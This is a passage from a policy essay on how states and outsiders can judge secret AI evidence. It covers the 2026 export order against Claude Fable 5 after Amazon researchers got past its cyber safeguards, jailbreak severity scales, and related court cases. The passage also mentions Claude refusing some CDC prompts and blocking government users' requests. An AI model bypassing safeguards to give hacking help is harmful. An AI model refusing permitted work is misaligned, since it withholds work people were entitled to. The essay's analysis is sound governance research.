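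| 3 from A's group, 3 neutral, none from B's | Breach | No finding |
| 3 from A's group, 1 neutral, 1 from B's | Breach | Breach |

If each state's members always vote for their own side, their six votes cancel out. Under a simple majority rule, the three neutral members then decide the outcome, and State A needs two of them. Suppose the breach is real and each neutral member independently has an 80 percent chance of recognising it. The chance that at least two do is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90 percent. The other six members could still question witnesses and look for errors.

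Under the stricter rule, State B's three members could block every finding by voting together. If each independently had a 30 percent chance of voting to confirm a real breach, the chance of at least one such vote would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If they all voted the same way, it would be 30 percent. The rule therefore depends on State B choosing people willing to disagree with one another and with their government.

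Another weakness is that a finding can pass even when two of the three neutral members reject it, as in the last row of the table. The agreement could fix this by requiring two neutral votes under either rule.

Governments outside the dispute should give more weight to a finding that one of State B's panel members supported, because that member probably had something to lose by supporting it. But if all three neutral members found a breach and all three of State B's members voted no, the result would still be informative. The agreement could let a simple majority that includes two neutral members trigger temporary safeguards, and require at least one vote from every group for sanctions. Publishing the votes by group would show outsiders whether State B's members alone had blocked sanctions. The states would have to agree on these rules before a dispute, while neither knew whether it would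 be the accuser or the accused.

They would also have to decide whether the panel votes on each point separately or on the whole case. Suppose that to prove a breach, State A must show that the transcripts are genuine, that the instructions would work, and that ordinary users could get past the safeguards. Three members accept all three points. Two others doubt only the first, two doubt only the second, and two doubt only the third. Each point would pass by seven votes to two, so a panel voting point by point would find a breach, even though six of the nine members think State A has failed to prove one. Voting on the whole case is safer when sanctions may follow, because a majority then has to accept every point. The panel could still publish the count on each point.

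### Where the members could come from in 2026

National AI institutes employ many of the people with relevant experience. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards and details of how they worked. The two institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. But they are government bodies from closely allied countries, so their joint work is little evidence of whether rivals could do the same. In a dispute involving either country, their staff would suit the panel seats that governments fill themselves. Institutes in other countries, such as Singapore, might supply neutral members.

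The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI whose members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The General Assembly created it in 2025 to assess research on AI outside the military field, so it would be poorly placed to rule on weapons uplift. Some of its members could still join the list of neutral candidates, but the United States voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026 and might object to them.

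American and Chinese officials have found it difficult to discuss AI risks even in general terms. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Joint testing would require them to share far more. Researchers have had an easier time. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, by Levite, Lu and colleagues, brought together work by the Carnegie Endowment and a government-linked institute in Shanghai on how states publicly blame one another for cyberattacks. A similar group could list neutral candidates and try the tests on harmless tasks years before either government had to accept a verdict.

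## 2026: governments act on AI evidence the public has not seen

In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to two commercial AI models based on test results it did not publish. No neutral panel existed to read them. Those known to have read them were officials, the companies involved and an outside expert chosen by the accused company.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only a small group of vetted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

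Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else and then described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

The next day, government officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m.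 it had cut off all users.

The letter was probably an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department does not publish these letters and has often used them to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. It had never used one so broadly. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written these powers for AI systems that the public uses online.

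The letter's demands became public because Bloomberg obtained a copy, but the reasons for them did not. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

### The government's account

Officials made their case mostly in interviews. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public account. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his statement that a partner trusted by both sides had got through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused.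 Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He thought any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious, and denied that the order was related to the company's earlier disputes with the administration.

Other officials supported this account, and some told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that, according to sources, the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A senior official said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough.

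At least five companies besides Amazon had called officials, according to Axios, and Fox Business reported that those companies had also found a workaround. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reported that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to audit the findings, and that the agency concluded a user could remove the safeguards. None of these accounts describes what those companies tested or how the NSA reached its conclusion.

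TechSpot, citing The Economist, reported Senator Mark Warner's account of a briefing on 11 June. Warner said the NSA's head, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. If this is true, officials had reason to worry about any route from a public model to Mythos's abilities. But the test was of Mythos itself, so it could not show whether Amazon's technique opened such a route. The NSA was also not a neutral auditor, as it had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to The Washington Post.

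Semafor reported another possible reason for the order, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company. If the suspicion did influence the order, Anthropic had no summary of that part of the case and could not respond to it, though it might have had usage records that would confirm or refute the suspicion.

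In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, faced questions in Congress. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also said that other departments had not conducted a review, because this kind of letter did not require one.

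### Anthropic's answer and an outside reader

Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of its behaviour. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Both sides may be describing the same conversations. If a company offers to investigate but will not withdraw its product within 90 minutes, the company and an official could sincerely disagree about whether it refused.

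Anthropic published its technical answer, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after the dispute ended. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

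This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. The vulnerabilities were already known and fairly simple, so the comparison could not show whether the technique would also have worked on a difficult flaw that only Mythos could find. That would have required testing it on hard, unpublished flaws. The comparison also covers only Amazon's report, and officials may have relied on the other companies' tests as well. The accused company ran the comparison, although anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it, because most of the other models are on sale.

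Before the order, Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who had worked on security at Microsoft and held two government advisory roles. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She thought the model had given help that people defending software need. Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, quotes her saying that restricting it had hurt national defence. She accepted that the technique was easy and could help attackers, but thought it was more valuable to defenders.

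Moussouris did what a cleared panel is supposed to do, but Anthropic had picked her, and an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the source suggested choosing her might have helped bring on the order. Her politics don't affect whether her technical reading was right, but her verdict could not reassure officials who had no say in choosing her. In an open letter, about 100 security professionals also called for the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do the same work.

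Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic, working with the government, trained a new filter and said it blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. But the filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but its post includes none of their results. If Anthropic reported this opinion accurately, the government's testers thought highly of safeguards that their department had treated as a threat to national security. These positions can be consistent because safeguards that resist nearly every attack may still have one dangerous gap. The reported opinion does not cover how dangerous Amazon's gap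 was.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Users were back where they had been before the order, as Fortune (2026) observed, though Anthropic had promised to work more closely with the government. Because the two sides settled, no court or panel decided whether the evidence justified the order. States A and B might reach a similar settlement if the laboratory patched its model. That could be the quickest way to make people safer, but other governments would not learn whether State A's accusation was sound.

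### Reporting how serious a jailbreak is without revealing it

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. In June, both Anthropic and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed criteria. A government could publish a score on each criterion and keep the prompts and the model's answers secret.

The scale Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others overlaps with the one in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

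| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate criterion |
| Does it work only in a single exchange, or also in long autonomous tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth |
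| How easily can others get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on each of the four criteria, and the total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may then raise the level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may never lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns level 0, however easy or widespread the jailbreak is.

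If each side in the June dispute had published its four scores on the scale, outsiders could have seen that the argument was about capability gain and asked for a test of that point alone. Anthropic said other models could do everything in Amazon's report, so its score for capability gain would probably have been zero, while Sacks's claim that the jailbreak gave people access to a cyberweapon implied a high score.

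A score is still only an opinion, and whoever gives it has to see the evidence. CNAS therefore proposes a permanent process in which CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models and then judge its severity. This would have filled the main gap in Anthropic's comparison, which reported only the tasks from Amazon's report. But both agencies are American, so a foreign government would have little reason to accept their scores in a dispute with the United States.

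The rule on capability gain also has a weakness. Anthropic measures the gain against what attackers can already get, including from other AI models. Its example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This is sensible for a single model, but if three companies' models all gave the same dangerous help, each company could score its own jailbreak at zero by pointing to the other two. A fixed baseline would prevent this, and States A and B would need one for uplift tests anyway.

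The score depends partly on discoverability, which ranges from zero for a technique that only a trusted researcher knows to full marks for one that is already public. Publishing the proof of a jailbreak would therefore make the jailbreak more severe, which is a good reason to report the scores but withhold the prompts.

### Two courts and one thin file

Anthropic was already fighting the government over another security finding. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American business. Challenges under the two statutes he relied on go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and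 Washington, D.C.

Anthropic received letters announcing the designation on 4 March but had to wait for the full reasons. According to its brief (Anthropic, 2026), the formal determination in the Washington case was dated 3 March but did not reach the company until 19 March. In the California case, the government handed over the documents behind its decision only after Anthropic sued.

On 27 August 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She called the record "slim". The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by a senior official, Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it could not reach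 a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

The remaining argument was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that the department had punished the company for criticising the government. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

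In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. Anthropic openly builds restrictions into Claude before delivering it, so the majority did not need to find that the company could secretly control an installed model. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed.

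Lin had considered similar incidents and found them harmless. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had also reportedly questioned Claude's use in the military operation in a remark to a contractor. Amodei then confirmed to the department, before the designation, that the company had no objection.

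The judges disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The statute in Lin's case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before the appeals court in Washington covers the risk that "any person" may do so, or may otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. A supplier that limits its product for reasons of conscience fits the second description more easily. The judges also disagreed about the department's motive. Lin concluded that it was retaliating for speech, while the appeals court's majority concluded that it was rejecting a supplier that would not accept an essential contract term.

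Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*) and has since asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

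In August, the same appeals court had refused to guess at the Pentagon's redacted reasons for listing the drone maker DJI. In Anthropic's case, the court could read the reasons, and so can the public, because both judgments discuss them at length. Outsiders can therefore see that the judges disagreed mainly about the law and about what a few incidents proved, which nobody can yet say of the Fable 5 order.

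### The undisclosed framework for reviewing new models

The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House says it finalised the framework on 1 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the administration has described it only in general terms and has not disclosed its contents, the participating companies or its legal basis.

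Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested those details in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments to enforce the request. It argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

The administration calls the framework voluntary, and a company may well prefer early testing to a sudden ban. But Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the process. An official had also told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government.

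If a rule is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model broke it, even if they see every test result. If the government published the rule that Fable 5 had supposedly broken, outsiders could at least argue about whether a narrow jailbreak should count. There is a case for hiding the test questions, but the harm in publishing the legal basis or the list of companies is much harder to see.

### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

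On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

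American and British agencies had aimed to move to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). On 2 December the NSA told the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Three days later, the companies said this announcement had referred to their discoveries. They are now moving their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

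A weakness can justify hurry even if it is not an immediate threat. The NSA has said that hostile states are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. But a bank could not tell from these statements whether to finish its own switch in 2027 or 2031, because that depends on which algorithms are weak and how much work an attack would take.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has provided the only outside confirmation so far. After a briefing from the United States, it said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). It also saw no immediate threat. The agency has the expertise to judge such a claim and had no part in the discovery, so its confirmation adds some evidence. But a government that distrusted both countries would give that confirmation less weight, because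 the agency belongs to a close US ally and heard about the discovery from Washington.

Investors had to guess how serious the findings were. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to Bloomingbit (December 2026). Bloomingbit also relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance. That offered little comfort to Bitcoin's owners, because Bitcoin's signatures rely on different mathematics. These reassurances also help attackers narrow their search for the weakness, since the companies have ruled out the new standards and the newspaper has ruled out RSA-2048.

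Cryptographers could not examine the result, but some defended the research. Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, wrote that week that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies might be able to prove more without publishing an attack, for instance by breaking a challenge that outsiders set, but this would probably reveal which algorithm was weak.

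### Who could check the evidence in each case

| Case | The company affected | Independent readers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order | Read Amazon's report; received only verbal evidence from the government | Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose | Summaries from both sides |
| Supply-chain designation | Received the full reasons weeks later or after suing | Judges in two courts | The reasons, as the judgments describe them |
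| Release framework | Participants presumably know the terms | None known | A general description |
| Cryptography weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI made the discoveries | Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing | The companies' statement and official warnings |

Of the independent people who read the evidence, only judges had power over the government, and they saw it only because the relevant laws let Anthropic sue. The designation was still in dispute more than eight months later, whereas negotiation ended the Fable 5 order in 18 days. A company losing customers every day may reasonably prefer to fix the alleged flaw, even if it never finds out whether the accusation was true.

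The cryptography announcement needed less checking than the others because it accused nobody. If the weaknesses turn out to be minor, organisations will have spent money on an upgrade that most of them had to make by 2031 anyway. A false accusation against Fable 5 would have needlessly deprived its users of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI also stood to lose as well as gain from the announcement, which made their unreleased models look powerful but committed both companies to an expensive migration and gave governments another reason to regulate them.

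## When people accept findings they cannot check

A finding can be true even if the procedure behind it was unfair, and people can accept one that is neither true nor fair. In 2003 the American and British governments persuaded many people that Iraq had banned weapons when it had none. The IAEA's allegation about an explosives chamber at Parchin was probably right, although Iran never got to examine many of the documents used against it. Katie Moussouris may have read Amazon's report on Fable 5 correctly, but officials had no reason to accept a reader Anthropic had picked.

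People often call a finding "legitimate" without saying whether they mean that it was fair or that others accept it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates the two meanings. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules and penalize violations, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. Surveys can measure this belief but not whether it is justified.

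### The case against secret evidence

Secret evidence can hide errors and bias, and it lets officials use their power without having to defend how they used it. In 1795, Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this test as "hypothetical publicity", because the official only has to imagine the announcement. Suppose State A's principle is "we will punish foreign laboratories on charges we refuse to describe". The principle fails the test because no other state would sign an agreement that said so. But State A could openly announce that only biologists accepted by both sides will read dangerous transcripts, and the arrangement would still work.

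Kant's test therefore leaves room for keeping particular facts secret. In a 1996 essay on the principle, the legal philosopher David Luban discussed applying the test to the policy of keeping something secret rather than to the secret itself. A police force can publicly defend its use of undercover officers without naming any of them.

Imagining that a secret policy has been announced is a weak safeguard because the official who wants the secrecy also judges whether the policy passes this test. People outside the government might raise objections the official never thought of.

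### The case for accepting it under conditions

Thompson (1999) argues in *Democratic Secrecy* that democracy requires publicity, but that some policies citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in the open. He holds that a government may keep a secret if citizens and their representatives can openly debate the decision to keep it. He also suggests limiting secrecy by time, so that officials disclose the policy later, or by extent, so that they reveal part of it and hide the rest.

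A requirement that the rules be public would rule out the Trump administration's framework for reviewing new AI models, whose rules are secret. The requirement is less helpful once someone is accused of a breach. Citizens can debate a rule that lets State A withhold "instructions that would help someone make a weapon", but they cannot tell whether a particular blacked-out passage contains any, so somebody who has read the passage has to check that the rule covers it. A vague rule, such as one that allows secrecy whenever national security requires it, would let State A withhold almost anything.

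*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, an essay that revisits Thompson's argument, starts from the idea that political authority is "content-independent", meaning that people have a reason to obey a legitimate decision because of who made it, whatever it says. If so, citizens might owe some obedience to a decision whose reasons they cannot see. But a breach finding requires more than obedience. An importer can comply with a ban on the laboratory's model while doubting that the model ever helped anyone make a weapon, but a government deciding whether to impose its own sanctions has to judge whether the accusation is true.

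Buchanan and Keohane set a standard for international institutions, which cannot hold worldwide elections. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, deliver benefits that no feasible alternative could provide much better, and follow its own procedures. It should not persist in violating basic human rights. Outsiders must also be able to get enough information to judge whether it meets these conditions and to challenge its goals.

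They compare an institution that withholds information to someone selling a used car. If the seller will not let a mechanic examine the car, the buyer can reasonably assume something is wrong with it. They therefore propose a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency".

Their argument for making the presumption so strong works badly for hazardous evidence. They say that more public discussion can correct the harms of too much openness, while citizens have no democratic response to secret action by unaccountable officials. Discussion can correct a misleading statistic, but it cannot make people forget how to grow a pathogen. The car comparison still helps, because the buyer doesn't need to understand engines if a mechanic the seller did not choose inspects the car, and a cleared panel can play that part.

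Their standard also depends on campaign groups, researchers and journalists who each hold some of the information. They argue that officials behave better because officials cannot predict when someone will combine it. This roughly happened with the Douma cylinders, where independent investigators worked from public videos, but there may be no information about State A's intercepted message outside the government. The standard also requires consent from democratic states. If State B is not a democracy, its refusal matters little under the standard, even though its cooperation may decide whether the agreement works.

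In cybersecurity, Eichensehr (2020) proposes a more specific rule. She argues that international law should require a state that publicly blames another for a cyberattack to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. She says that the United States, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have been blocking the development of such standards. The state would not have to publish every document. State A could meet much of the requirement by naming the model version and the type of task, since any government with access to the model and its own biologists could then run a similar test in private.

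### Who makes the accusation

Cyberattacks are the closest tested case to a dispute over closed AI evidence, because governments often name a culprit without publishing their evidence. But the most detailed experiment on accusations between states concerns war crimes. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) reports an October 2024 survey of 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. All respondents read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One randomly chosen group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, another read that the International Criminal Court (ICC) had, and a control group read neither accusation.

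The respondents saw an accusation and the accuser's name, but no evidence. Chaudoin and Lim then asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes. They grouped respondents by whether their initial trust in the accuser was above or below their country's median, and did the same for their initial belief that Russia had broken the laws of war.

| Views before the accusation | Change after ICC accusation | Change after US accusation |
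|---|---|---|
| Trusted the accuser, doubted Russia's guilt | +2.8 points | −0.3 |
| Trusted the accuser, thought Russia guilty | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Distrusted the accuser, doubted Russia's guilt | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Distrusted the accuser, thought Russia guilty | −3.0 | −4.4 |

Only the two larger American effects were statistically significant on their own at the usual 5 percent level. The gap between the ICC's 2.8-point gain and its 3-point loss was also significant, so the court persuaded some people more than others. Overall, the American accusation made people less likely to believe Russia was guilty, and the court's accusation made almost no difference.

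Chaudoin and Lim explain the backlash with Bayes' rule. Suppose someone in an undecided country thinks there is a 40 percent chance that State B's laboratory crossed the red line. If she expects State A to be right 70 percent of the time, its accusation should raise her estimate to about 61 percent. If she expects it to be right half the time, her estimate should stay at 40 percent. If she expects it to be right only 35 percent of the time, her estimate should fall to about 26 percent, because she treats State A's accusation as evidence that State B did not cross the line.

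The real shifts were far smaller than in this example, probably in part because most respondents had been hearing such accusations for more than two years. A new accusation about an unfamiliar AI model might produce larger shifts.

Trust in the accuser also changed. On a 100-point scale, trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 points after its accusation, while trust in the ICC rose by about 1.8 after an identical one. Chaudoin and Lim suggest, but did not test, that people may assume a court has weighed evidence under a fixed procedure. If so, a known procedure can persuade people who never see the evidence, and could do so even when the court has done its work badly.

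In all four countries, average trust in the ICC was already higher than in the United States. The gap was largest in Turkey, where trust averaged 54.6 out of 100 for the court and 36.3 for the United States, and smallest in India, at 72.8 and 67.7. A new AI panel would hear its first case without an established reputation.

### Secrecy, experts and stated doubt

Secrecy can make information more persuasive than it deserves. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they judged the information in government documents to be of higher quality when it was secret. The researchers explained in The New York Times that the information was otherwise identical.

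People seem more sceptical of an accusation when an intelligence agency vouches for it than when independent experts do. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) reports two experiments on the American public that tested who could convince people that a government had correctly identified a cyberattacker. Democrats and Republicans both responded much more favourably to the experts. This suggests that a cleared panel could be more convincing than an agency, provided that people regard its members as independent.

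These results are compatible. A "secret" label makes a document look valuable when nobody disputes it, but an agency's endorsement also makes people think about the agency.

Agreement between political opponents also helps people accept a finding. *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity* (Kreps and Das, 2017) found that Americans were more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack if both political parties agreed on who was responsible. This agreement had a smaller effect than American deaths, but it increased support for a wider range of responses.

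Confirmation by an ally is harder to assess. *Re-ordering accountability* counts 20 cases between 2015 and 2025 in which two or more states jointly blamed someone for a cyberattack, most often through an endorsement by an alliance or regional body. Governments evidently think such support is worth having, but the count doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind. Allies who read the same intelligence also add little, because their judgments aren't independent. Other research that Chaudoin and Lim review suggests that approval from an international body persuades people most when it goes against the wishes of powerful members. A confirmation from a government that would have preferred a different answer is therefore worth more than several from close allies.

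Accusers lose support when they admit doubt. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Jardine, Porter and Shandler gave 2,025 Americans pairs of scenarios and asked whether to retaliate and against whom. In one pair, intelligence agencies were 70 percent certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40 percent certain that Britain was responsible for the other (Georgia Tech, *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, 2024). Support for retaliation fell as the stated certainty fell, and it fell further when the suspect was an ally, because people gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than they did rivals.

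This gives governments a reason to overstate their confidence. It also means a weak case against an unpopular country may get more support than it should. *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* argues that when people cannot tell who carried out an attack, they rely on a narrow range of explanations from political leaders and blame familiar enemies, which encourages conspiracy theories over time.

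The public accepts some secrecy. In three survey experiments on covert operations, *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) found that Americans preferred openness only slightly and cared much more about whether the operation succeeded. An experiment in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* found that people disliked secret talks but were more willing to accept them if secrecy protected sensitive information than if it protected the government from criticism at home. Both studies concern secret policies, which people can at least judge by their results. A breach finding that prevents an attack may leave no visible result, so State A cannot count on success to justify its secrecy.

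### Releasing part of the evidence

On 3 February 2022, the US State Department said that Russia was planning to fake a video of Ukrainian aggression. When a reporter, Matt Lee, repeatedly asked for evidence, the department's spokesman, Ned Price, replied that he had already provided it, meaning the announcement itself. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* links reporters' doubts to earlier intelligence failures.

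Russia invaded three weeks later. The invasion supported the broader American warnings, though it did not prove the claim about the video. According to The Strategist's *Presenting intelligence*, publishing intelligence did not deter Russia, but it helped unite other countries after the invasion, especially in Europe, and overcome some lingering distrust. Nobody can say how those countries would have reacted without the disclosures, because the invasion gave them a strong reason to unite anyway.

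Everyone could soon see whether the Ukraine warnings had come true, an advantage that most AI accusations would lack. If State A warns that a model could help someone make a weapon, years without an attack would not show that the warning was wrong.

Even a small release of evidence can rule out some suspicions. Slate's *Trust but Verify—if You Can* (2017) observed that the US government had made many accusations about cyberattacks that year but published little support for them, so readers could suspect that the government had no evidence beyond what private security firms had already found. The article argued that even a couple of original forensic details would have been valuable. State A could publish the date of its tests, the model version and the number of conversations in which the model refused.

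### Six conditions and four cases

A study by RAND, which Microsoft sponsored, lists what makes a cyber accusation credible: strong evidence, relevant skill, a record of accuracy, a reputation for being unbiased, and an open method that includes independent review. Outsiders cannot judge the strength of evidence they have not seen, so they need procedures that stand in for it. The following six would give an undecided government reasonable grounds to rely on a closed finding:

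1. The rules on secrecy are public before anyone makes an accusation.
2. The accused receives a gist specific enough to answer, as European courts require.
3. Someone with a reason to look for mistakes reads the full evidence and challenges it in the closed room.
4. Readers who disagree with the finding can publish their reasons, without the dangerous details.
5. A custodian preserves the evidence, and a fixed timetable requires someone to consider releasing it.
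6. Outsiders can check how well earlier findings by the same body have held up.

The last condition would also discourage overconfidence. If a panel had issued 20 findings at 80 percent confidence, later evidence should support about 16 of them. If it supported only ten, governments would know to discount the panel's next finding. An AI panel will not have 20 findings for many years, so at first it could build a record by judging test cases whose answers the organisers already know.

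| Condition | Iran | Douma | Fable 5 | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules | Partly: Iran's duties were public | Mostly | No | No |
| Gist | Yes, but without many of the originals | Yes, by 2023 | No: verbal evidence only | Nobody accused |
| Challenge in the closed room | No | No, though Syria could test samples | No | No: an allied agency confirmed it |
| Published dissent | No | No: it leaked | Only from outsiders | None known |
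| Later release | Israel seized related papers | Only through leaks | Anthropic's account only | Methods still secret |
| Checkable record | Partly: later evidence supported several allegations | Partly: laboratories passed tests but remain unnamed | None published | Partly: anyone can run Anthropic's earlier HAWK attack |

None of the four cases included a proper challenge to the evidence in closed session. Such a challenge is clearly possible, because lawyers in the aircraft subsidy cases read the other side's secret figures and argued about them before the panel. It is also the condition that would have helped most in the Fable 5 dispute. An expert acting for Anthropic, with access to the government's tests, could have asked whether the jailbreak worked on difficult software flaws, which neither side's public account settled.

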